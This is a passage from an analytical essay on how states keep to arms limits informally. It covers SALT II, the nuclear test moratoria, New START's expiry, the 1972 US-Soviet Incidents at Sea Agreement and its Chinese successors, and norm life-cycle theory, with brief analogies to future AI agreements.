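This duty is weaker than a duty to comply. If a treaty allows 1,320 launchers, one extra launcher probably does not defeat its purpose, but a single nuclear explosion might well defeat the purpose of a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions.

A government can also end the duty easily. In May 2002 the United States told the United Nations that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed 16 months earlier. The position is less clear under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, but no president has formally renounced the American signature. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remained a signatory.

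Article 18 does not apply to a treaty that has expired. The parties then have no legal duty to keep to its limits, and any restraint is a political choice.

### SALT II, 1979–86

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It also set three lower ceilings, mainly on missiles that carry several warheads. It was due to expire at the end of 1985.

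| Ceiling | Limit | American total, end of November 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles with several warheads | 820 | 550 |
| Land-based and submarine launchers for such missiles | 1,200 | 1,190 |
| All of these, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,321 |

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the SALT II treaty, and the Senate never held one. Each government said it would keep to the terms as long as the other did. They were already doing this with the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, which had expired in 1977.

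Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, and in 1981 his administration told Moscow that it would not ratify the treaty. It believed this ended its duty under Article 18 and left only a political commitment. Reagan kept that commitment. In May 1982 he said the United States would do nothing to undercut the existing agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

This arrangement preserved the treaty's ceilings but not its cuts. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed, so a treaty in force would have required it to scrap about 250 of them. It never did, and in practice Washington treated 2,504 as the Soviet limit.

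The United States gave up little by keeping to the limits until its new Trident submarines arrived. Each carried 24 missiles, while the older Poseidon submarines carried 16. In 1985 the seventh Trident submarine would have raised the American total from 1,190 launchers to 1,214, above the ceiling of 1,200. Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle the missile tubes of the *Sam Rayburn*, a 20-year-old Poseidon submarine, which brought the total down to 1,198. The Soviet Union also retired older missile submarines as it launched new ones.

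By then the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of several breaches. SALT II let each side deploy one new type of light land-based missile. The Soviet Union was developing two, the SS-24 and the SS-25, but said the SS-25 was only a modernized version of an older missile. The administration also accused Moscow of having more than 2,504 launchers and bombers, and of encrypting the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, which made the missiles harder to assess.

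In May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer base decisions about American forces on the SALT limits. He still retired two more Poseidon submarines to make way for the eighth Trident, but said this was because overhauling them would cost too much. One had been badly damaged when it ran aground that March. On 28 November the Air Force put into service its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, which took the United States one over the limit of 1,320.

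Reagan could have stayed within the limit by retiring one more old submarine, so the breach was deliberate, though as small as possible. The Soviet government said in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being. Neither side began a rapid build-up, and in 1991 they signed START I, which set a lower ceiling of 1,600 launchers and bombers each.

The agreed numbers helped SALT II last as long as it did. Rivals who do not talk have little reason to choose the same numbers, but negotiators had already chosen these. Both sides could also count silos, submarines and bombers from space. Most disputes were about questions that satellites could not settle, such as how much the SS-25 resembled its predecessor.

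These advantages still existed in November 1986, but the administration now believed that Moscow was breaking the treaty while the United States kept to it. Several administration officials had also disliked the treaty from the start, so it is hard to say whether the alleged breaches were more a cause of the American decision or an excuse for it.

### The nuclear test moratoria

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without an agreed text. Their negotiators in Geneva were trying to write one, but could not agree on how to detect underground explosions or how many inspections to allow. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb two months later.

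The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the work must have begun while the Soviet Union was still officially observing the halt. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September.

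The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the three governments could detect from a distance. They avoided the argument about inspections by allowing underground tests, which inspectors would have been needed to check. Both superpowers went on testing underground for decades.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, is one of the clearest successes of states keeping to a treaty that was not in force. It did not enter into force until 1990, but the United States and the Soviet Union both said in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime. Neither side abandoned the limit, although the Reagan administration alleged that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded it. Many seismologists thought that American methods overestimated the size of Soviet explosions.

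Unilateral gestures were less successful. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

### From the moratoria of the 1990s to the test ban

The end of the Cold War made nuclear tests less valuable. The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990, and Gorbachev declared a new moratorium a year later. France suspended testing in April 1992. The United States last tested that September. Congress then imposed a nine-month pause, which President Clinton extended. Britain, which used the American test site, had to stop too.

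France resumed testing in September 1995 and stopped for good the following January, after six more explosions. China kept testing until July 1996 and then declared its own moratorium. Both therefore finished the tests they most wanted before accepting a permanent ban.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but enters into force only once 44 named states have ratified it. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Nine of the 44 are not among them: the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The last three have never signed, so Article 18 does not bind them. They are also the only states that have openly tested since 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea six times between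 2006 and 2017.

The CTBT's monitoring network is running even though the treaty is not in force. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, says in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the network works better than the negotiators expected. But short-notice inspections of suspicious sites cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

### The allegation against China

In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China. The admiral he had nominated to lead US Strategic Command said Trump probably did not mean explosive tests (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, 2026). Russia's defense minister nevertheless advised starting preparations for full-scale tests at once.

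In February 2026 Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion near its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. According to RFE/RL's *New START*, he cited a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 and said there was "very little possibility that it is anything but an explosion". He also said China had used decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China denies breaking its moratorium.

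The Arms Control Association says data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. A very small nuclear explosion can look like a conventional blast or a minor earthquake. American intelligence may have other evidence, but nobody has independently confirmed the charge.

The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree that the test ban forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Yeaw said that the United States would not keep to this zero-yield standard if its rivals did not. He ruled out a return to the huge atmospheric tests of the Cold War. But even a small American test would end a pause that has lasted since 1992, and Russia has said it would test if the United States did.

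As of October 2026, no state was openly violating the ban. The UN's disarmament chief warned in August that any new test could set off an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The United States has blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognize decoupled tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites, which they could adopt before the treaty enters into force.

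The United States has had less reason to test than the others. It has carried out more than half of the 2,000 or so nuclear explosions in history, so a permanent halt preserves its lead in test data. It also maintains its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. This helps explain why the United States still refrained from testing after the Senate rejected the treaty. It is less helpful in explaining China's restraint, since China has carried out only about 45 tests and is expanding its arsenal.

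### The end of New START

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It could be extended only once, and the two governments extended it in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sharing data, though it said it would keep to the limits.

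On 22 September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government had sent no formal reply when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

That day, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* described a possible informal deal. Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, had discussed the treaty with Russian officials in Abu Dhabi during talks on Ukraine. According to one source, both sides would observe the terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new treaty. An American official said the deal would have to be "a handshake", because the law did not permit another extension. Two sources said both presidents still had to approve it.

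Officials then gave conflicting accounts:

- Trump's press secretary said she was not aware of any deal, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty.
- The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and start talks soon. But he also said it was hard to imagine an informal extension, as Isachenkov (2026), in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, reports.
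- Yeaw said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement.

The State Department's arms control officials had not taken an active part in the Abu Dhabi talks, so Yeaw might not have known about a private promise. Or the envoys may have discussed a deal that neither president approved. Nobody has published a text or announced an approval, so there is little basis for treating the handshake as a commitment.

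Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that his country's "moratorium" would last only as long as the United States did not exceed New START's limits, and that Washington seemed in no hurry to exceed them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States has promised nothing, so its restraint is at most tacit.

Relations have not improved much since. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said in July that Washington had chosen an arms race, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). In October he saw no basis for resuming arms control talks, as RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports. The three-power declaration of November set no limits. Putin's offer covers one year, so Moscow will soon have to decide whether to continue.

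### What both sides have deployed since

The two countries last made declarations under the treaty more than three years ago. The only figures for 2026 are outside estimates by Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists.

| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads, last declared | 1,550 | 1,419 (March 2023) | 1,549 (September 2022) |
| Deployed missiles and bombers, last declared | 700 | 662 (March 2023) | 540 (September 2022) |
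| Warheads on missiles, early 2026 estimate | | about 1,370 | about 1,600 |

In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) say that Russia appears to remain below the limits. They estimate that its missiles carry slightly more warheads than the limit of 1,550, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether Russia is a few dozen over or under. They found no sign of a large increase. The second Trump administration had also kept within the limits as of February.

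The limits restrict the two countries in different ways. According to its last declaration, Russia had room for 160 more missiles and bombers but only one more warhead. The United States had room for 131 more warheads but only 38 more missiles and bombers. Satellites can be used to count missiles and bombers fairly well, but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States therefore finds it hardest to check the warhead limit, which is the one that restricts Russia most.

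In January 2025 the State Department said that Russia might have exceeded New START's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but it had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above it. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends Trump's decision to let the treaty lapse and argues that without verification Russia could cheat at little risk. That is probably true of small breaches, but a few dozen extra warheads would hardly change the balance between arsenals of this size. The argument will become stronger if American estimates get worse as the old data age.

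Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, supports observing the treaty informally. She told the Senate in February that facing a rapid Russian build-up and China's at the same time would harm American security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Russia might also add warheads faster than the United States if both countries started.

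Neither the United States nor Russia can expand its whole force quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side fully loaded every missile and bomber. Crews could arm bombers within days or weeks, but adding warheads to submarines would take months because each submarine has to return to port. Changing the warheads on all of Russia's land-based missiles could take several years. Full loading would leave American submarine crews with less choice about how many warheads to fire at once.

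The United States has begun to prepare for larger forces. To comply with New START, the navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to start reopening them after 1 March 2026. If the navy reopened and loaded all 56 tubes, and nothing else changed, the American total would rise from 662 to 718. In October 2026, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026) still listed 20 working tubes per submarine.

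*The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes a simpler replacement. The United States, Russia and China would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the others did. All three are already below that number, and Lewis estimates that China has about 492. They could check compliance mostly by satellite. The promise would not limit warheads, and officials would have to decide whether China's empty silos count. It would mainly give the three countries time for talks, and it would require little of them because none would have to dismantle anything.

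The United States and Russia were in a similar position after START I expired in December 2009, 14 months before New START took effect. According to Lewis, the United States proposed a short political pledge not to exceed the old limits, but Russia refused, partly because foreign inspectors could be admitted only under a ratified treaty. The two presidents settled for a joint statement that they would continue to work in the spirit of the old treaty. The two countries were close to finishing a new treaty then, but they are not negotiating one today.

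### Why some limits lasted longer

The most important condition seems to be that states have little reason to exceed the limits. The 1958 halt collapsed when the Soviet Union wanted to test a new generation of weapons, and the SALT II limits ended when the Reagan administration decided that restraint was no longer worthwhile. In repeated-game terms, the gain from cheating (T − R) had grown, or the value of continued restraint had fallen. The current test moratoria have lasted much longer, while the major powers have had less need to test.

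The negotiated limits still matter. The United States cut up the *Sam Rayburn*'s missile tubes to comply with a limit in a treaty it had refused to ratify. Limits also affect what governments later want. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington and Moscow both planned their new nuclear forces on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's levels. Partly for that reason, they now have few spare missiles and submarines with which to exceed the limits quickly.

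Arms limits seem able to hold for at least a few years without working inspections. SALT II had none, and New START's limits have apparently survived more than six years without them. But both treaties limited large objects that satellites could count. An AI treaty would have to limit something that rivals could observe about as well, and no such treaty yet exists for states to keep informally. If the United States and China negotiated one, its definitions and thresholds could be useful even if the Senate never ratified it, but they would probably not be enough to restrain a government that thought exceeding them would win it a decisive advantage.

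## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a code of conduct

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is a code of conduct for American and Soviet warships and military aircraft that meet on or over the high seas. It is less famous than the two arms control agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the same Moscow summit in May 1972, but those have both ended, while it was still in place between the United States and Russia in 2023. American and Soviet behavior at sea in the 1960s does not fit well with the idea that the agreement wrote down restraint the two rivals already practiced.

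### Collisions and mock attacks

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy, which had mostly stayed near home, began following American ships across the world's oceans. The naval historian David Winkler's *Conflict and Cooperation* (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1996) describes how Soviet ships harassed American carriers that were launching aircraft or taking on supplies. The Soviet ships aimed weapons at the carriers, fired flares, shone searchlights to blind the crews and maneuvered dangerously close.

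The Americans did much the same. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the US Navy, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken." He had played it himself as captain of a destroyer in the Baltic in 1962. The Soviets protested most about American jets flying low over their ships.

On 10 May 1967, a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS *Walker*, which was hunting submarines in the Sea of Japan. A second Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker* the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that the government consider letting the navy fire in such cases. On 16 April 1968, President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks on safety at sea. The following month, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of an American carrier, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China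 Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The Soviet government still did not take up the offer of talks.

It accepted on 10 November 1970. The evening before, a Soviet destroyer had collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal*, and Soviet sailors had died. The American diplomat who received the acceptance wondered whether the collision had prompted it. Winkler doubts this, because no bureaucracy reacts overnight. He suggests several other motives:

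- The Soviet fleet had grown so fast that officers in their early thirties commanded its new missile ships. A senior Soviet captain told an American delegate that some of them might lack maturity and ship-handling skill.
- The Soviet merchant fleet had grown from 2 million tons of cargo capacity in 1945 to more than 13 million, and Western navies could easily harass it.
- The Soviet Navy ranked low among the country's armed services. It would gain prestige from being the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart.

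Winkler relies mainly on American documents and interviews with Western officers, so these Soviet motives are informed guesses. Moscow could have had any of them without noticing any American restraint.

### What the negotiators left out

To prepare for talks with the Soviets, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study in February 1971 of possible proposals and their military and intelligence implications. John Warner, then under secretary of the navy, led the American side in the first round, held in Moscow that October. The two delegations reached a provisional understanding, partly because the Soviets agreed to postpone questions that Warner's instructions did not cover, mostly about encounters between aircraft. But according to Sonnenfeldt's *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (1971), Warner expected Moscow to withhold final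 approval until a second round had dealt with some of its concerns.

The second round took place in Washington in May 1972. Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet Navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May. The negotiation took two nine-day sessions. William D. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to naval staffs holding practical discussions away from political attention. Nixon's planned trip to Moscow also helped. The two governments announced it during the week of the first round, and the deputy head of the American delegation concluded that there would be a deal, because leaders like to have something to sign at a summit.

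The delegations also saved time by leaving out two difficult subjects. One was encounters between submarines, which the Americans insisted on excluding. Smith gives no reason, but submarines depend on hiding, and two crews can hardly keep a safe distance if neither is supposed to know where the other is.

The agreement also omitted a fixed minimum distance between ships, which the Soviets wanted. American naval intelligence objected that its ships needed to get close to Soviet ships. The Soviets could look over American warships during hundreds of port visits, while their own were much less accessible. American officials also feared setting a precedent for the law of the sea negotiations then under way. The Soviets conceded on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question, and they raised it at later meetings without success. Some American participants told Winkler that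 the proposal had probably been a sincere attempt to make encounters safer.

A fixed distance would have been a clear line of the kind Schelling recommended. The duty to keep clear that replaced it let two captains honestly disagree about what was too close. But the vaguer rule made the agreement possible, and the two navies could later argue over particular cases at the yearly meetings the agreement set up.

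### The rules

| Situation | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Ships operate close together | Stay far enough away to avoid any risk of collision |
| A ship is near the other side's formation | Do not hinder the formation's maneuvers |
| A ship is watching another | Keep a safe distance and do not "embarrass or endanger" it |
| A ship is launching or recovering aircraft, or resupplying at sea | Keep well clear and do not hinder it |
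| Any encounter between ships | Do not aim weapons in a mock attack, launch objects towards the other ship or light up its bridge |
| An aircraft approaches a ship or another aircraft | Use great caution. Mock attacks, stunts over ships and dropping dangerous objects near them are all forbidden |
| A submarine is exercising with surface ships | The surface ships must signal that it is there |
| A planned activity could endanger ships or aircraft | Normally give three to five days' notice |

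Many of these rules restate or extend ordinary seamanship. Article II requires commanders to observe the international regulations for preventing collisions, often called the rules of the road. Pedrozo argues that the article reaffirmed the two countries' duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention towards new collision regulations that had not yet entered into force. That can't be quite right, because governments did not adopt the new regulations until October 1972, so neither country could have signed them when they made the agreement. Collision regulations from 1960 already existed. The bans on mock attacks and searchlights were more specific to rival navies.

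The agreement also gave the two navies a direct channel for complaints. If one navy thought the other had broken a rule, it complained through the other's naval attaché in its capital, without waiting for the foreign ministries to exchange notes. The navies met each year, alternately in Washington and Moscow, to review incidents. During the first year they worked out special signals that let a captain tell the other side what he was about to do.

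### The annual reviews

Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in May 1973, told his colleagues not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. When the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel told his counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans were still searching it. This was untrue, but Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty, according to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016). The review produced a protocol, signed on 22 May, in which each side promised not to make mock attacks on the other's merchant ships and other nonmilitary vessels.

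The reviews continued after détente ended. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that May's review, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the Soviets could treat a delay as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed to deal with complaints like these. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the US delegation went to Moscow on time but declined the usual sightseeing. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

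The navies kept the details of their reviews confidential, which made it easier to admit fault. A Soviet admiral once conceded that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and said the pilot would be punished. An American diplomat who attended reviews in the mid-1980s called this unheard of in arms control talks.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Participants thought the agreement reduced incidents at sea. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Pedrozo repeats another writer's figure that they fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years.

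A different count shows a much smaller change. According to Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's 2017 book lists about 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972 and more than 300 reportable incidents since. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year afterwards. The two lists probably do not measure the same thing. The later one includes incidents with China, and a navy with a complaints procedure has a reason to record minor cases that it would once have ignored. The earlier period includes Soviet attacks on American surveillance aircraft in the 1940s and 1950s, which were much more serious than a close pass. Neither set of figures is good enough to measure the agreement's effect.

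Even a real fall from 100 to 40 could have had causes other than the agreement. Governments tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely anyway. Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving in 1972, and the young Soviet captains were gaining experience. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several benign years before changes in American strategy brought the two fleets into closer contact, which suggests that part of the early improvement came from fewer meetings.

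The Middle East war of October 1973 was the agreement's first big test. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo says no serious incident occurred between them and gives the agreement part of the credit. Fear of a superpower war would also have made captains careful, and the 1973 war is a single case.

Better evidence comes from the 1980s, when relations were poor and the fleets met more often. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, its navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement, and the interference stopped. In routine cases, Lehman said, the Americans raised new forms of Soviet harassment at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers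 after the Soviets complained. These accounts come mostly from American officers who valued the agreement, but unlike the annual totals, they link particular complaints to particular changes in behavior.

The agreement did not prevent deliberate collisions in the Black Sea. On 12 February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed the USS *Yorktown* and the USS *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships were sailing through waters Moscow claimed as its territorial sea to challenge its rule that foreign warships needed permission. The 1972 agreement covers the high seas, and better ship handling would not have resolved the legal dispute. The two governments settled it in September 1989, when Moscow accepted that warships may pass peacefully through territorial waters without asking.

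Russian aircraft have also tested the agreement more recently. In February 2017, a Russian attack jet flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. Richard Moss, a historian at the Naval War College, argued in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that it might be time to set fixed distances for aircraft, since radar and GPS now make distances easy to measure and planes no longer need to come close to watch a ship. He noted that American captains must defend their ships against hostile intent, which is hard to judge when a jet is seconds away. The two navies still met to review the agreement that July.

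### Was there any restraint to codify?

The United States and the Soviet Union had tolerated each other's spy satellites for about nine years before they wrote that tolerance into their arms agreements. Their navies wrote rules because no comparable restraint had developed at sea. Ships were colliding when the United States proposed talks, and Smith mentions another serious collision in October 1971, the month the talks began.

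The harassment had limits, which could support the view that the agreement codified an existing norm. The *Walker* did not open fire, the attacks were mock ones, and captains playing chicken relied on each other not to shoot. This looks like tacit restraint, but both sides also had good reason to fear a war, so deterrence explains their behavior at least as well. The agreement also banned the provocations that might have ended this restraint, rather than writing down the restraint itself.

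The negotiators mostly codified older rules that were already in writing. Sailors of every country followed the collision regulations, and the agreement applied them to encounters in which warships had been ignoring them. The case therefore fits a different path, in which alarming incidents lead to written rules, and regular meetings then turn the rules into habit. If AI sabotage followed this path, governments could agree on rules without first building a long record of leaving each other's data centers alone.

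Conditions at sea were unusually favorable to a code of conduct, though. Harassing a carrier brought little lasting advantage, and the victim always saw who was doing it. The agreement did not require either navy to give up a ship, a weapon or a mission. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project might gain much more and have a good chance of hiding its role.

Other governments found the 1972 model useful. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that concluded agreements of this kind with Moscow. Applying the model to China has been harder.

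### The American arrangements with China

The American and Chinese defense ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It included confidential annual meetings like those in the 1972 agreement, but not the earlier agreement's signals. The American delegation kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it recalled the Cold War.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days after its emergency landing. The two sides discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement that autumn, but the meetings did not settle the underlying dispute about surveillance.

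In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies meeting in Qingdao, China, endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding set of signals for ships that meet unexpectedly. That November, the American and Chinese defense ministers signed a memorandum on safe behavior that repeated the 1972 ban on aiming weapons in mock attacks. They added rules for aircraft the next year. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler observes that the two countries now have most of what made the U.S.-Soviet agreement work, but the confrontations continue.

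His main explanation is that the two governments want different things. The United States wants its crews to be safe in waters it considers international. China wants its crews to be safe too, but it also wants foreign forces to leave. China argues that military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast, is a hostile act, while the United States considers it lawful. The Soviet Union mostly shared the American interest in free movement at sea because its own fleet operated worldwide. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive so that others would go away. If he is right, the aggression is deliberate, and rules against reckless behavior don't address it.

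Pedrozo points out that a navy-to-navy agreement would also not cover civilian crews. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the underwater cable of an American surveillance ship, the USNS *Impeccable*, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency halt. A Chinese naval vessel was present but left most of the harassment to others. Two fishing boats harassed another American ship that May. The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents announced in September 2026 could have a similar gap if the companies and hackers involved in an incident do not answer to the officials who use the channel.

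Pedrozo had other objections to an American-Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. He thought it would raise the standing of a navy much weaker than the Soviet one, and that the ordinary collision regulations were enough. He also expected China to use the negotiations to demand minimum distances and then push American surveillance out altogether. His point about weakness is much less convincing now, because he counted no Chinese aircraft carriers in 2012 and China has since commissioned three. His fear about minimum distances is more persuasive, because the Soviet Union asked for them too and China has a stronger motive to do so.

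Beijing has almost the opposite difficulty, because agreed rules for how closely a Chinese ship may approach an American surveillance ship could imply that the American ship is entitled to be there. China accepted such rules in 2014 without accepting that conclusion, so the objection does not rule out an agreement, but it gives Beijing a reason to treat the rules as less important than the dispute over access.

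Winkler proposes an agreement at a higher level. Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, asked whether the understanding with Moscow should be between the two navies or the two governments, and Warner and Gorshkov eventually signed on behalf of their governments. The Chinese arrangements are only between defense ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan. The reviews with the Soviets survived worse quarrels with only one notable delay, of six months in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments might keep the meetings going in a crisis. But it would not settle whether American ships may gather intelligence off China's coast, and China has little reason to make those missions safer while it is trying to stop them.

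## When informal norms become written agreements

Restraint toward spy satellites came before the written agreement, while restraint at sea mostly followed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink, sets out the best-known theory of how norms spread, in which the written agreement usually comes early.

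### The life cycle of a norm

A norm emerges when campaigners persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink call these campaigners norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work through, and their success depends heavily on the words they choose. Opponents of female genital mutilation, for example, made little progress while people called it "female circumcision".

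A norm reaches a tipping point when enough states adopt it, which rarely happens before about a third have done so. Scholars date the tipping point for women's suffrage to 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention in the United States. By then 20 countries had given women the vote, and some 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Every country that acted before 1930 had faced strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but some that acted later had faced none. About 60 states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

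Which states join also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain both produced landmines, so their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 mattered more than the same decision by a country that had none. The ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

In the cascade that follows the tipping point, states adopt the norm quickly because others already have. Governments and campaigners praise states that join and shame holdouts. Leaders respond because they want to look legitimate to their own citizens, to belong, and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalization, people stop debating the norm. Few people now ask, for example, whether armies should spare medics. Soldiers and lawyers learn the norm in training, and following it becomes a habit.

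Written rules usually come before the cascade and help cause it by making clear what counts as a violation and how other states should respond. They are not essential, since women's suffrage began to spread quickly without any international agreement. In this model, a written agreement mainly serves to win over states that do not yet follow the norm, whereas the hope for AI is that an agreement would record restraint the main rivals already practice.

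### Where the model fits badly

The tipping point is much easier to find afterwards than to predict. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. The campaign against alcohol never reached that point, although many of its organizers also organized the campaign for women's suffrage, which did. One suggested reason is that norms spread best when they promise equality or protect innocent people from bodily harm. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, doubts that such qualities decide which norms spread, because he thinks chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that states still allow.

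Counting the states that have joined a treaty is a poor way to judge arms control among great powers. More than nine-tenths of the world's states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it is still not in force, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. The idea of critical states explains both results, but it also makes the one-third threshold almost irrelevant. If only two or three rivals can build a weapon, all of them are critical, and the last to join has no large group of similar states to conform to. Dunant's followers could shame a government by pointing to its neighbors, but this is harder with a superpower, which has few peers and whose most important peer is its enemy.

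One part of the model does apply to rivals. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that officials who regularly work together on technical problems may develop habits of trust, and that norms can change as a by-product. The American and Soviet navies' yearly reviews worked somewhat like this.

Other scholars object that the life cycle makes norms look too settled. In *Norm(ative) Change in International Relations*, the political scientist Antje Wiener argues for studying norms both as facts and as expressions of value, and asks whether today's disputes are changing particular norms or transforming international law itself. Governments that accept a norm can still disagree about what it requires. The Soviet Union and the United States both said they were observing the 1962 understanding on Cuba while arguing over whether it covered submarines.

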